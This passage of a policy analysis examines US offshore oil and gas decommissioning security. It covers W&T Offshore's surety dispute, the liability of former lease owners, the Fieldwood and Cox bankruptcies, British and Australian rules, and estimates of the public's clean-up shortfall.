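| Applied | $11.3 million | $11.3 million |
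| U.S. Fire | $93.5 million | $93.5 million |
| Philadelphia Indemnity | Not given | $71 million |

W&T put the total at $254.7 million, about 34 times what it had paid for all its bonds that year. Even in mid-2026, it had only $194 million in cash and available credit. The Sompo companies asked for the full $55 million, even though BOEM had already cancelled $13.1 million of their bonds because W&T had finished the work those bonds covered.

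W&T sued the Sompo companies in August 2024. Three other sureties then sued W&T for breaching its indemnity agreements with them, and a federal court in Texas combined the cases in November. W&T argued that it had paid the negotiated premiums and that its finances had not materially changed, and it accused the sureties of colluding in violation of antitrust law. The sureties called the dispute purely contractual and asked the court to dismiss the antitrust claims, as Law360's *W&T Offshore, Inc. et al v. Endurance Assurance Corporation et al* (2024) reported.

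U.S. Specialty and Philadelphia Indemnity settled in June 2025. According to W&T Offshore's *Form 8-K* (2025), they withdrew their demands and agreed not to ask for collateral or raise premiums on existing bonds before the end of 2026. They can still demand collateral sooner in some cases, such as when W&T misses a premium, W&T enters insolvency proceedings or someone makes a claim against one of their bonds, but by then W&T might have little collateral left to give.

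The settlement also makes it more expensive for W&T to give collateral to other sureties. If W&T settles with another surety by posting collateral worth 20 percent of that surety's bonds, for example, it must give U.S. Specialty the same percentage. On $111 million of bonds, that would be about $22 million.

Two of the remaining sureties asked the court to order W&T to post about $105 million before trial. They were presumably U.S. Fire and Applied, whose demands add up to that amount. In June 2025, a magistrate judge recommended denying the request because the sureties had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm, according to W&T Offshore's *W&T Announces Positive Court Finding Regarding Remaining Surety Provider Claims* (2025). The district judge agreed in March 2026, and Law360 reported that the magistrate had described the sureties' allegations as "speculation".

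The court refused to order collateral before trial but had not yet decided whether the indemnity agreements entitle the sureties to it. W&T Offshore therefore overstated the result when it announced that the magistrate's recommendation effectively nullified the sureties' demands. The cases were still going in August 2026, when W&T put its possible damages claims in the hundreds of millions of dollars, before tripling under antitrust law.

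The refusal shows a difficulty for sureties. Courts usually don't treat a loss of money as irreparable, because the party that lost it can collect damages later. But a surety wants collateral because the operator may be unable to pay later. If the surety has to wait for clear signs of insolvency, it may be too late to get any.

For the public, the existing bonds matter more than who holds the collateral. A surety that loses this kind of dispute normally still owes the regulator the full amount of its bonds. The bigger danger is that sureties stop issuing new bonds, or that their demands take the cash an operator needs for clean-up. If W&T had tried to meet all the demands at once, it might have run out of money.

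The case is only partial evidence that sureties withdraw when risk rises. W&T says its risk had not changed and objects to what it calls the sureties' "changed business model". The sureties may have become more worried about offshore oil companies in general, or, as W&T alleges, they may have used their market power. A third major surety did not ask for collateral or try to raise premiums. Together with the two that settled, it provided nearly 70 percent of W&T's bonds.

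The dispute also gives some support to IPAA's argument that the surety market could not supply the security required by the 2024 rule, which was about $7 billion, or 15 times W&T's total. But IPAA represents companies that would have had to buy the bonds, and one company's dispute can't show how much security sureties would offer at a higher price.

### When the guarantor and the operator weaken together

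A guarantor's average chance of failing can be a poor guide to whether it will be solvent after the operator fails. Suppose an operator has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year and its guarantor has a 2 percent chance. If the two risks were unrelated, the chance of both failing that year would be 0.2 percent.

Now suppose that one year in ten brings a slump in oil prices:

| | Operator fails | Guarantor fails | Both fail |
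|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Slump | 55% | 11% | 6.05% |
| Average over all years | 10% | 2% | 0.65% |

The average risks are the same, but the two companies now fail together more than three times as often. If the operator has failed, the chance that the guarantor has also failed is 6.5 percent, up from 2 percent. The example still assumes that the two failures are unrelated within each kind of year. A parent company is usually more exposed than that, because its subsidiary's losses are also losses for the parent.

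BOEM's earlier practice made this problem worse. Under guidance from 2008, about two dozen companies that BOEM had excused from posting supplemental bonds used the same waivers to guarantee other companies' clean-up, according to BOEM's *3PG Evaluation Paper*. The same financial strength backed both their own obligations and other companies'. BOEM stopped accepting such guarantees in September 2016 but kept the existing ones in force. The NRC goes further by letting a licensee that no parent controls guarantee itself if it passes a financial test, according to NRC guidance. A self-guarantee adds no money from anyone else, so its value depends entirely on the NRC noticing trouble and getting other security in time.

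A surety spreads its risk over many clients, but this helps less if they all produce oil in the Gulf. Suppose a surety with $500 million of capital has issued a $50 million bond for each of 20 producers like the one above. In a normal year it can expect one failure and a loss of up to $50 million. In a slump it can expect 11 failures and losses of up to $550 million, which is more than its capital. Yet each bond is within the US Treasury's limit, which is generally 10 percent of a surety's capital for a single bond unless others share the risk.

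A real surety would probably have reinsurance and clients in other industries, so it could survive a slump that ruins the offshore industry. But BOEM's exemptions leave sureties with the riskier part of the offshore market. Failures can also spread from one client to another. W&T Offshore spent $16.4 million in 2024 on decommissioning properties it no longer owned, after other companies failed to do the work. BOEM could measure this risk by adding up each surety's offshore bonds and comparing the total with the surety's capital.

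A large bank usually depends less on one industry than a parent company or a specialist surety does, so its letter of credit offers the best protection against a slump in oil or electricity prices. But a weak operator tends to have trouble getting one.

| Instrument | Cost to the operator | Speed of payment | Risk of failing along with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A yearly premium (1.6% for W&T in 2024), and sometimes collateral | Slow if the surety disputes the default, faster if it must pay automatically on leaving | Moderate, but high if the surety has many clients in one basin |
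| Letter of credit | A bank fee and less room to borrow | Usually days | Low if the bank is large and diversified |
| Parent guarantee | Little or no cash upfront | Quick if the parent has cash, otherwise slow | High if the parent is in the same business |

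## Liability of former owners

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2024 that BOEM held about $3.5 billion in bonds and other security for offshore clean-up, roughly a tenth of what Interior now expects the work to cost. For most of the rest, the government relies on the current and former owners of the leases.

### One lease sold twice

Suppose company A leases a block of seabed and builds a platform. It sells the lease to B, which drills a well from the platform and later sells to C. C drills a second well, then goes bankrupt before cleaning anything up. With made-up costs, the companies owe the following:

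| Facility | Clean-up cost | Built by | Companies that owe the clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $30 million | A | A, B and C |
| First well | $8 million | B | B and C |
| Second well | $7 million | C | C |

The regulations call the main ownership interest in a lease "record title." Under 30 CFR 556.604, every current and former holder of record title is jointly and severally liable for decommissioning obligations that accrue while it holds that title (eCFR, *Lease Term and Obligations*). A sale doesn't end this liability. Section 556.710 lets the government hold the seller responsible if any later owner fails to do the work (FindLaw, *What is the effect of an assignment of a lease*, 2025).

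A therefore still owes for its platform, but not for wells that other companies drilled after it left. According to FindLaw, a buyer must fix existing problems on the lease, properly abandon all its wells and reclaim the site, so B owes for the platform as well as its own well. After C fails, BSEE can order B to do $38 million of the work, or order A to do the $30 million of work on the platform. Only C owed for the second well, so the $7 million for that well has to come from C's security or remaining assets, and otherwise from the public.

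A's liability stops growing when BOEM approves the transfer, which may be some time after the companies sign the contract. If B drilled its well in between, A would owe for that well too. Liability for additions to an existing structure is harder to divide. If B built an extra deck on A's platform after the approval, A would owe for removing the platform but not the deck, and the two companies could easily disagree about how much the deck added to the removal cost.

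Some companies own only the right to drill and produce in part of a lease, such as the rock below a certain depth. Section 556.605 limits their liability to obligations that arise from that part while they own it. A company with rights only to the deep rock would not be liable for an old shallow well, but the holder of record title would.

The company that removes the platform may not be the one that finally pays for it. If B does the work, the regulations let it seek the cost from earlier owners. But if B promised in the sale contract to protect A from this expense, B would probably have to bear it. Because liability is joint, the government doesn't have to wait for the two companies to settle who pays.

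### How BSEE orders former owners to do the work

BSEE formalised its procedure in a rule that took effect in May 2023. Under BSEE's *Risk Management, Financial Assurance, and Loss Prevention* (2023), former owners that receive an order normally have these deadlines:

| Days after receiving the order | What the former owners must do |
|---|---|
| 30 | Start looking after the site through a single company, which tests safety valves, drains vessels and checks for pollution |
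| 90 | Choose one company to run the decommissioning |
| 150 | Submit a plan and schedule for BSEE's approval |

Former owners must then decommission the site on the approved schedule. BSEE can fine a company that doesn't look after the site or submit a plan, and the company could lose the right to operate offshore. If one former owner appeals, BSEE can still proceed against the others. The current owner also remains responsible.

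BSEE originally proposed 60 days for choosing an operator and 90 days for the plan. It allowed more time after companies objected that a failed owner might not hand over its records or let them onto the platform. The extra time seems reasonable, because a company that sold a platform 20 years ago may know little about its present condition. The 30-day deadline covers the most urgent risks in the meantime.

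The more important change, which BSEE proposed in 2020 but later dropped, would have required it to start with the most recent former owner and work backwards, except in cases such as emergencies or unreasonable delay. In the example, BSEE would have gone to B before A. Supporters argued that the most recent seller was the most likely to hold a bond from the failed company, so starting there would release the money sooner. One opponent replied that platforms could deteriorate, and more companies become insolvent, while BSEE worked its way back to a company that could pay.

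BSEE kept the freedom to decide case by case which former owners to pursue. Bud's Offshore Energy's *Decommissioning certainty* (2023) objects that this lets the agency choose among them arbitrarily, although the agency had promised the industry certainty. The complaint is fair from A's point of view, because A may have sold to a sound company and had no say in the later sale to C, yet BSEE could pursue A first because A has the most money. But if B is financially weak, requiring BSEE to try B first would mainly cause delay. BSEE could publish the factors it considers without committing to a fixed order.

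It is also unclear how far back the liability goes. Bud's Offshore Energy notes that some former owners sold their leases before a 1997 rule established sellers' liability. Former owners of the Californian lease with the abandoned platforms Hogan and Houchin already dispute their liability. The government approved the lease's transfer to Signal Hill, the last owner, in 1991, and they argue that this approval left the clean-up to the buyer. In November 2020 BSEE ordered ConocoPhillips, Devon and Occidental to pay for the clean-up. The order was still in dispute in May 2026, according to IPAA.

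### Fieldwood's second bankruptcy

The largest test of former owners' liability so far is the bankruptcy of Fieldwood Energy, a private oil company. In 2013 Fieldwood bought Apache's shallow-water business in the Gulf for $3.75 billion and took on clean-up obligations then valued at about $1.5 billion. Apache would still have to pay to clean up the old facilities if Fieldwood failed, so it required letters of credit and a trust that received a share of the fields' profits.

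Fieldwood first went bankrupt in 2018. In that reorganisation, Apache agreed to accept surety bonds in place of some of its letters of credit. Fieldwood filed for bankruptcy again in August 2020, after oil prices collapsed during the pandemic. The government claimed that Fieldwood had more than $7 billion of decommissioning liability, covering hundreds of wells and platforms.

The reorganisation plan divided most of the leases into three groups:

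| Leases | Who took them | Who pays for the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Deepwater fields and some shallow-water leases | QuarterNorth Energy, a new company owned largely by Fieldwood's lenders | The new company |
| Former Apache leases | GOM Shelf, a separate company | Income from the leases, then Apache's security, then Apache itself |
| Leases that neither company took on | Nobody, because Fieldwood abandoned them | Co-owners and former owners |

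Apache, Chevron and the Department of the Interior supported Fieldwood's reorganization plan, and both oil companies said they would honour their clean-up liabilities. BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, Hess and a group of insurers opposed it, arguing that the new companies would be short of cash and that former owners would have to pay for the clean-up. BP put its possible costs at $340 million, according to OE Digital's *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan*. Shell objected to any release of Apache from its obligations, presumably because other companies with a share in the same leases would then have had to pay more.

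Some of the sureties withdrew their objections after reaching a deal with Fieldwood (Archer 2021, *Fieldwood Energy Files Ch. 11 Cleanup Bond Deal*). On June 25, 2021, the judge overruled the objections about who would pay to shut down the platforms (Archer 2021, *Fieldwood Energy To Get OK For Ch. 11 Plan*). Fieldwood's Chapter 11 plan took effect on August 27. It included settlements with the federal government and several former owners, according to Davis Polk, the law firm that advised a group of the lenders (*Fieldwood Energy emerges from chapter 11 bankruptcy*).

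On September 8, less than two weeks after the plan took effect, GOM Shelf told BSEE that it couldn't pay for work it already owed on some of the leases. BSEE then ordered Apache, as a former owner, and other owners to do the work. At the end of 2021, Apache's parent company put the likely cost at about $1.2 billion, expected to recover $740 million from the security, and recorded a loss of $446 million for the rest.

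In June 2023, four insurers sued in a Texas court to stop Apache from drawing on the bonds and letters of credit, claiming that they no longer had to pay. The court refused to block the payments while the case continued. Apache collected the full amount of the letters of credit, but the insurers refused to pay on the bonds. In September 2024, the bankruptcy court ruled that the insurers' lawsuit violated its order approving the Fieldwood plan, and the insurers appealed. Apache had exchanged some of its letters of credit for bonds in 2018, and the bonds proved much harder to collect.

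IPAA reports that taxpayers paid nothing for Fieldwood's clean-up and considers this proof that joint liability works. The case is strong evidence that the government can recover very large sums when the former owners are major oil companies. But it doesn't show that Fieldwood or its investors bore the cost. Fieldwood's lenders ended up with much of the valuable deepwater business, while former owners got back many of the old wells and platforms.

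### Should a strong former owner excuse the current one?

The 2024 rule doesn't let current owners rely on the financial strength of former owners, as Midstream Business' *New BOEM Regulations Raise Industry Decommissioning Obligations* explains. Interior's 2026 proposal would excuse a current owner from providing security if a liable former owner is rated BB- or better. This change accounts for most of the proposed cut in security.

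Suppose A in the example has a strong credit rating, B and C have none, and the lease has few reserves left. Under the 2024 rule, C would have to post security for the full $45 million clean-up. Under the proposal, A's rating would excuse C from posting security for the platform, which accounts for $30 million of that cost. A isn't liable for the two wells, so BOEM could still require C to post up to $15 million for them.

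Interior argues in the Federal Register that a bond for the platform would mainly protect A. A simple calculation supports this. Assume that C has a 20 percent chance of failing before it removes the platform, and that A would then have a 2 percent chance of being unable to pay. Without a bond, the expected losses are:

- for A, 0.20 × 0.98 × $30 million = $5.9 million
- for the public, 0.20 × 0.02 × $30 million = $0.12 million

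Almost all the benefit of a bond would go to the former owner. If the former owner is a company like ExxonMobil or Chevron, it is hard to justify making the current owner buy a bond just to protect the taxpayer.

The argument is much weaker for a former owner that barely meets the proposed threshold. If A's chance of being unable to pay were 16 percent, the 20-year default risk calculated earlier for a BB- company, the public's expected loss would be $0.96 million, eight times as much. A slump that ruined C could also weaken A, which would raise that loss further. Counting only investment-grade former owners would avoid much of this problem, and it might keep most of the savings if IPAA is right that nearly every lease has a major oil company among its former owners.

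BOEM acknowledged in its economic analysis of the proposal that counting on former owners could overstate how well the public is protected, because oil prices affect every producer. IPAA replies that the whole industry has never failed at once and that the government would lose money under any system if it did. But a much milder slump could cost the public money if it bankrupted the current and former owners of a few leases. A bond would still help in that case, provided the surety could pay.

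Critics also worry that new wells could go without security. Under the proposal, BOEM "may" require security for work that the former owner doesn't owe, but it doesn't have to. BOEM would need to track which company built each facility and update its demand whenever the current owner adds one. If it were slow to notice C's second well, C could fail before providing security for it. The legal dispute over old sales raises a similar problem, because a former owner's credit rating doesn't help if a court decides that the owner owes nothing. BOEM could reduce both risks by requiring security automatically for new facilities and by counting only former owners whose liability is clear.

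### Large sellers and independent buyers

Over the past four decades, the major oil companies have sold most of their shallow-water leases to smaller independent producers. A bond that the buyer posts with the government would protect the seller at the buyer's expense, which helps explain why API and LMOGA oppose counting former owners' ratings and IPAA supports it.

IPAA argues that many sellers took a higher price instead of security from the buyer, knowing that they would remain liable. Making the buyer post a bond now would protect those sellers from a risk they were paid to keep. A buyer that had already given the seller private security could also have to pay for two bonds covering the same work.

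This is a good argument against making buyers protect sellers that knowingly took the risk, but it is less clear how many sellers did. BOEM's analysis found that sellers began regularly protecting themselves only in 2014. IPAA says sellers had always accounted for the liability, usually through the price, but it offers no prices from actual sales. If some sellers underestimated the risk, they were not fully paid for it. The public didn't agree to these sales, so their terms can't determine how much protection the public should have.

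Large sellers also have a practical objection, since they can't reopen a sale from 2005 to negotiate their own protection. In its request for comments, Interior raised the possibility that companies would keep more money in reserve against old liabilities or make fewer deals. IPAA doubts this because former owners have always been liable. IPAA seems mostly right, although a seller that expected the 2024 rule to take effect could reasonably have counted on the extra protection.

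### Whether sellers can police buyers

Interior expects sellers to do some of the government's work. A seller that remains liable has a good reason to check the buyer's finances, and the Federal Register notice cites evidence that sellers now require their own bonds or make the buyer put money in a trust. Sellers can also refuse to sell. A seller may be better at this work than BOEM in some ways, since it knows the facilities and can adjust its terms to the buyer.

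How much this helps depends on what the seller asks for. Suppose the seller thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will have to pay for a $30 million clean-up. It could add $6 million to the price or require the buyer to post a $30 million bond, and either could be a fair deal for the seller. But only the bond gives the buyer a reason to prepare for the clean-up, because the buyer must repay the surety for any loss. The buyer doesn't get the extra $6 million back if it cleans up.

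For this reason, IPAA is unconvincing when it argues that prices have already dealt with moral hazard, the risk that a company will neglect a cost because somebody else will bear it. Its argument that independents want to keep a good reputation because they hope to buy more leases from the majors is more convincing. But reputation matters less to a company that is close to bankruptcy or doesn't plan to buy more leases.

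Sellers also have little control over later sales. A can study B's accounts and negotiate a bond, but it may have no say when B sells to C ten years later. B remains liable too, so it has a reason to choose C carefully, but only if it expects to survive. BOEM can check every buyer and refuse to approve a transfer until the parties have met its demands for security, according to Liskow's *BOEM's New Financial Assurance Requirements for Federal Oil & Gas Leases*. If A's credit rating reduces the security BOEM can demand from C, however, this check will do less to keep out weak buyers. A could protect itself by requiring in the first sale contract that any later buyer take over the bond.

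Even a careful seller may not get enough security. Apache had a trust, letters of credit and bonds, yet expected them to cover only about 62 percent of its costs. The public was still protected because Apache could pay the rest. A smaller former owner with the same shortfall might have gone bankrupt too. Sellers also have little reason to ask for security on wells the buyer drills later, since they won't have to pay to decommission them.

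The record of losses is more favourable to IPAA, which reports that less than 1 percent of the $17 billion of clean-up liabilities in offshore bankruptcies since 2009 went unrecovered, all of it on leases with no former owner to pursue. Signal Hill may be an exception. These figures suggest that holding former owners liable is very effective when they exist and can pay. They are weaker evidence on whether sellers chose sound buyers, because the $17 billion includes only liabilities whose owners went bankrupt.

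A low loss rate also doesn't mean that companies clean up on time. Besides the overdue wells mentioned earlier, GAO counted 507 platforms in the Gulf past BSEE's deadlines as of June 2023. IPAA points out that companies have removed more than 80 percent of all the platforms ever installed there, and an average of 76 a year since 2020. At that rate, removing the overdue platforms alone would take almost seven years. The 80 percent figure also includes platforms that the majors removed over many decades, so it isn't good evidence about the independents that own the old leases now.

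The delays matter because former owners usually step in only after the current owner has failed. A platform might stand unused for years while a solvent owner puts off the work, and it may be more dangerous and expensive to remove by the time a former owner gets an order. BSEE can order a current owner to remove idle equipment without waiting for a bankruptcy. Using that power earlier would probably protect former owners as well as the public.

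### Recalling former owners in Britain and Australia

In Britain, the government has more choice over which former owners remain responsible. Under the Petroleum Act 1998, it serves notices on a platform's owners, and sometimes on related companies, requiring them to submit a decommissioning programme. Once the government approves the programme, these companies are jointly liable for carrying it out. When one of them sells its share, the government can withdraw the seller's notice if the remaining companies look financially strong enough.

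Section 34 of the Act lets the government impose the decommissioning duty on a company that held an interest at any time since the first notice for that platform, including a seller it has released. In the example, the government might release A when B takes over, then reimpose the duty on A after C fails. Under the US rule, A would have remained liable throughout.

The practical difference may be small for A, because a release that the government can reverse isn't worth much. The decommissioning security agreements described earlier therefore often continue to protect British sellers. The security is recalculated each year, so it can grow with the cost of clean-up, whereas a fixed bond may gradually become too small. Apache's shortfall shows why yearly recalculation could be valuable to a US seller, though a buyer may not be able to afford the larger amount when oil prices fall.

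Australia strengthened its rules after a seller escaped this kind of liability. Woodside, one of the country's largest oil and gas companies, sold an ageing production ship, the Northern Endeavour, and its oil fields to a small company called Northern Oil and Gas Australia. In July 2019 the offshore safety regulator halted production because of corrosion. The owner lost its income and soon collapsed, leaving the government to look after the ship and arrange its removal.

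The government responded with two measures. The first was trailing liability, which took effect in March 2022. If the current owner doesn't clean up, the authorities can order former owners to do it, as well as related companies and others that stood to profit significantly from the project. The rule covers companies that gave up their interest on or after January 1, 2021, so it doesn't cover Woodside's earlier sale. Unlike the US rule, it also prevents a parent company from escaping liability by putting the lease in a subsidiary with no money.

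The second was a temporary levy on offshore producers to pay for decommissioning the Northern Endeavour. Producers pay 48 Australian cents per barrel of oil, or the equivalent amount of gas, so a company that produces 50 million barrels a year pays A$24 million. Woodside pays the same rate as companies that had no connection to the ship. The levy spares taxpayers but is hard on careful producers, and payments depend on a company's output rather than the risk of its own clean-up.

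However, a levy can pay for facilities with no solvent former owner. In the US example, trailing liability wouldn't help with C's second well, because C is the only company that ever owned it. An industry fund could pay the $7 million, but C would have even less reason to set the money aside if it expected the fund to pay. The government would do better to require a bond before C drills the well, and keep the levy for cases where the bond is too small.

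## Bankruptcy and the offshore funding shortfall

A bankrupt operator still has to clean up its leases, but it can't pay everyone it owes. How much of its remaining money goes to cleaning up wells and platforms depends partly on whether the court treats this work as a debt or as a legal duty that comes before debts.

### Where clean-up ranks in a bankruptcy

A bankrupt US company usually either reorganises under Chapter 11 and tries to stay in business, or goes into Chapter 7, where a trustee sells its assets and divides the money among its creditors. Lenders that hold collateral have first claim on it. Administrative expenses, such as lawyers' fees and the cost of looking after the property, come next, and ordinary creditors share whatever is left.

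Suppose a failed company's assets sell for $100 million. It owes $80 million to a bank that holds all the assets as collateral, $40 million to suppliers, and $60 million of clean-up. Ignoring legal fees, the money would go to:

| How the court treats clean-up | Bank | Clean-up | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debt | $80 million | $12 million | $8 million |
| Administrative expense | $80 million | $20 million | Nothing |
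| Duty that comes before all debts | $40 million | $60 million | Nothing |

The bank loses money only if clean-up is paid for before all debts. Otherwise it has little reason to care whether the company can afford to remove its platforms. If the bank were owed $100 million, it would take everything the company had, leaving no money for clean-up even if clean-up ranked as an administrative expense.

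US law is closest to the middle row, though the courts have left gaps. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court held that bankruptcy could wipe out a clean-up order that the state had in effect turned into a demand for money. Bankruptcy law also generally lets a trustee abandon property that is worth little or costs too much to keep. A year after *Kovacs*, in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, the Court considered whether a trustee could abandon a contaminated site.

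The bankrupt company in *Midlantic*, Quanta Resources, had stored waste oil contaminated with toxic chemicals in New York and New Jersey. Its trustee abandoned the New York site, removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5 million cleaning up most of the site. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law that is reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

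The Court added that this exception doesn't cover speculative future violations. Lower courts have since disagreed about how dangerous a site must be for it to apply. A corroded well leaking oil would very likely qualify, but a sound platform that will become overdue for removal next year might not. Fieldwood, for example, was still able to abandon some of its leases.

The Supreme Court also didn't decide in *Midlantic* how clean-up costs rank against other claims. In 1998, the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana treated the cost of plugging a bankrupt company's inactive Texas wells as an administrative expense. Administrative expenses are paid before ordinary creditors' claims, but normally not out of a lender's collateral.

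The Supreme Court of Canada went further in 2019 in the case of Redwater Energy, the Alberta producer whose failure exposed the weakness of the province's asset test. Redwater's trustee wanted to sell the productive wells and disown the rest. Cleaning up the disowned wells would probably have cost more than the productive wells were worth, so the main lender wanted the sale proceeds. The court held, by five votes to two, that the proceeds had to go to clean-up first.

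The majority reasoned that the Alberta regulator was enforcing a public duty, not collecting a debt as a creditor. Canadian law let the trustee disown the wells, but doing so only protected the trustee from personal liability. Redwater's estate, meaning the assets left in the bankruptcy, was still responsible for the cleanup work.

The *Redwater* ruling has limits too. A regulator can still count as a creditor if it is sufficiently certain to do the work itself and then claim the cost. The company Redwater had no substantial assets outside its oil and gas business, so the court didn't have to decide whether assets from an unrelated business should pay for a company's wells. Neither *Midlantic* nor *Redwater* helps much when the estate has almost no assets.

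The Canadian rule probably has its largest effect before any bankruptcy. A bank lending to an Alberta producer knows that its collateral will be used to pay for clean-up if the producer goes bankrupt, so it has a reason to check the producer's old wells and to lend less if there are many. This makes borrowing more expensive for companies with many old wells, including those that would have cleaned up anyway.

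### How Interior claims clean-up costs

A company in bankruptcy must still obey the rules attached to its federal leases, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's audit *U.S. Department of the Interior Bureaus Must Improve Federal Oil and Gas Internal Controls*. The government has 180 days to file its claims, which cover both work already due and "protective" amounts for work that will come due when a well stops producing.

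A company that wants to keep or sell a lease generally has to fix its defaults on that lease first. This gives Interior strong leverage over valuable leases, which buyers want, but much less over worn-out leases that nobody will buy. BOEM acknowledged in its 2024 rule that assets left unsold at bankruptcy auctions can become orphaned.

Bankruptcy law also forbids the government to revoke or refuse a licence solely because a company has gone bankrupt. BOEM therefore has to get its security before the company files. It admitted in 2024 that it had sometimes failed to foresee financial trouble early enough to do this. If the company is then liquidated, the legal duty to clean up remains, but no company is left to carry it out.

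### How large the shortfall is

Estimates of the offshore shortfall range from about $100 million to more than $60 billion, mostly because they measure different things. Some include all clean-up for which companies have posted no security, while others include only the work that has no solvent owner, past or present.

In its 2015 report, GAO found that Interior held or had required about $2.9 billion in security against $38.2 billion in expected clean-up costs, or less than 8 percent. GAO told Congress in 2017 that Interior had waived security for about $33.0 billion of those costs because the companies responsible had passed its financial tests. That left $2.3 billion with neither security nor a waiver. Later government reports have used both the $33 billion and the $2.3 billion as the "uncovered" amount.

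Coverage had hardly changed eight years later. According to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024), the $3.5 billion of bonds that BOEM held in June 2023 covered only 5 to 9 percent of expected costs, which GAO put at $40 billion to $70 billion. BOEM estimated that it would hold only about $460 million if it fully applied its interim policy and released the bonds left over from older rules.

The main figures are:

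| Measure | Amount | Who would normally pay |
|---|---|---|
| All routine offshore clean-up | $35 billion to $41 billion (2025) | Owners, over several decades |
| Clean-up with no security posted | At least $36.5 billion (2023) | Current and former owners, if they are solvent |
| Clean-up with no solvent owner, past or present | $109 million to $183 million (2025–26 sources) | Any bonds, then the public |

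GAO's estimate of unsecured costs is close to Interior's newer estimate of total costs because GAO started from the older, higher range. If BOEM still holds $3.5 billion, the newer range leaves $31.5 billion to $37.5 billion unsecured.

The public is most likely to pay for the orphaned work that bonds don't cover. *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), filed by the Center for Biological Diversity and other environmental groups, put orphaned liability from nine bankruptcies at over $183 million. Bonds covered only about a quarter of that, which leaves roughly $137 million for the public to pay, less than half a percent of all offshore clean-up costs.

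The energy consultancy Opportune (2026) cited a lower BOEM figure of about $109.1 million in a discussion of 12 bankruptcies since 2016. That figure excludes $24 million of Californian clean-up that BSEE ordered former owners to pay for, and the environmental groups may have counted older bankruptcies. The two totals are still fairly close for sources on opposite sides of the bonding dispute, and both are very small compared with the unsecured total.

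Opportune calculated that orphaned costs were 1.3 percent of the $8.4 billion of clean-up that the 12 companies owed. That percentage may be too high, because the government's claims against two companies alone, Fieldwood and Cox Operating, came to more than $11 billion. Opportune probably used the companies' accounts, which discount future costs.

The public's likely bill is small but has been growing. In June 2023, BOEM listed $34 million in unsecured costs for orphaned wells from five bankrupt companies, according to the Inspector General's audit. If that list is comparable with the environmental groups' figures, the uncovered amount quadrupled in two years. Bankruptcies have become less common since 2019, according to the Federal Register.

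Today's orphaned total leaves out companies that haven't failed yet. Interior's estimates for its 2026 proposal can be used to roughly calculate what could be orphaned next. Excusing leases with an investment-grade former owner would remove $5.8 billion of the roughly $7.0 billion required by the 2024 rule. The other $1.2 billion is for leases that fail the reserves test and have no investment-grade company liable for the work. Most of the companies holding these leases may well finish the work, and BOEM already holds some security from them. But $1.2 billion is about nine times the present uncovered amount, and it is a better guide to the public's risk than $36.5 billion.

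A single storm could also push costs above these estimates, because Interior's totals cover only routine work. Removing a storm-damaged structure can cost 15 times as much as removing an intact one, according to Interior documents cited by GAO. In 2004, a hurricane set off a mudslide that destroyed a Taylor Energy platform and 25 wells and started the longest-running oil spill in US history. Opportune reports $432.5 million of financial assurance for Taylor alone, more than twice the environmental groups' figure for all orphaned work.

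### Cox Operating

GAO counted 37 bankruptcies among offshore operators between 2009 and early 2024, consistent with Interior's later figure of "more than 30". Cox Operating's bankruptcy was among the largest. Cox had 435 platforms in June 2023, according to Bud's Offshore Energy's *2024 Gulf of America compliance data and the Cox bankruptcy* (2025). That was more than a quarter of the roughly 1,600 left in the Gulf.

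The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Failure to Decommission Offshore Platforms* (2025) found that BSEE issued Cox and its subsidiaries multiple violation notices between February 2014 and October 2022 for failing to remove platforms, pipelines and wells within a year of their leases ending. Cox bought one of the subsidiaries, Energy XXI, in 2018, so some of the early notices may concern work that Cox inherited.

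Cox's executives told investigators that they had planned to start decommissioning in spring 2020 but the pandemic stopped them, and that severe hurricane seasons in 2020 and 2021 caused further delays. These obstacles were real, but they don't explain why work was already overdue before 2020.

Cox filed for Chapter 11 in May 2023 and switched to Chapter 7 in February 2024, and a trustee then began selling what was left. Interior claimed about $4.78 billion. Nearly all of it was a protective claim for clean-up at 276 properties, an average of about $17 million each. Unpaid royalties, inspection fees and civil penalties came to $544,918.

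Interior claimed the $4.78 billion clean-up cost to preserve its right to enforce the work. The figure isn't a forecast of what taxpayers will pay, because Cox's co-owners and former owners may be liable for much of it. W&T Offshore acquired some of Cox's properties, and its inspection record has been good so far. Bud's Offshore Energy lists 188 facility inspections at W&T in 2024, which led to only two complete facility shutdowns. Natural Resources Worldwide received further Cox interests in 2025 but doesn't appear to operate any platforms.

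It is hard to say what happened to the rest. Bud's Offshore Energy could not account for all 435 platforms from online government data, or tell how much clean-up remained. There appears to be no public total for the security that BOEM held from Cox, or for what former owners and the government have spent. Interior should publish these figures, because Cox would be one of the best tests of whether former owners protect the public.

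The Inspector General referred the case to federal prosecutors in Louisiana. The law allows criminal penalties for knowingly and wilfully breaking certain lease terms, but in January 2025 the prosecutors declined to bring charges.

### What the government has done with orphaned wells

Federal work on orphaned wells elsewhere in the Gulf gives some idea of what the public pays. In 2020, BSEE started looking for a contractor to decommission 15 orphaned wells and nine platforms, but it didn't award its first contracts until July 2023. It asked Congress for $30 million for the 2024 financial year to help fund such work. An earlier Opportune study, summarised by JD Supra, estimated that decommissioning the 15 wells would cost $37.7 million, or about $2.5 million each.

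BSEE awarded Promethean Energy a contract for nine orphaned wells about 12 miles off the Texas coast (ECO Magazine, *BSEE Awards Contracts Supported by Bipartisan Infrastructure to Remove Orphaned Offshore Infrastructure*). Some of the money came from a $64 million federal commitment for orphaned wells on public lands. BSEE later hired a contractor to decommission eight orphaned pipelines in the same area (BSEE, 2024).

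Opportune pointed out that $37.7 million was only 0.8 percent of what the government earned from offshore Gulf production in 2021. The public can afford a bill of this size, but those earnings were payment for its oil and gas, so they are not a good reason for taxpayers to cover the companies' clean-up as well.

The delay may matter as much as the cost. BSEE took about three years to hire its first contractors, and an unplugged well can corrode and leak in the meantime. A bond would have provided the money sooner, but BSEE would still have needed somebody ready to do the work.

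### Missed deadlines and few penalties

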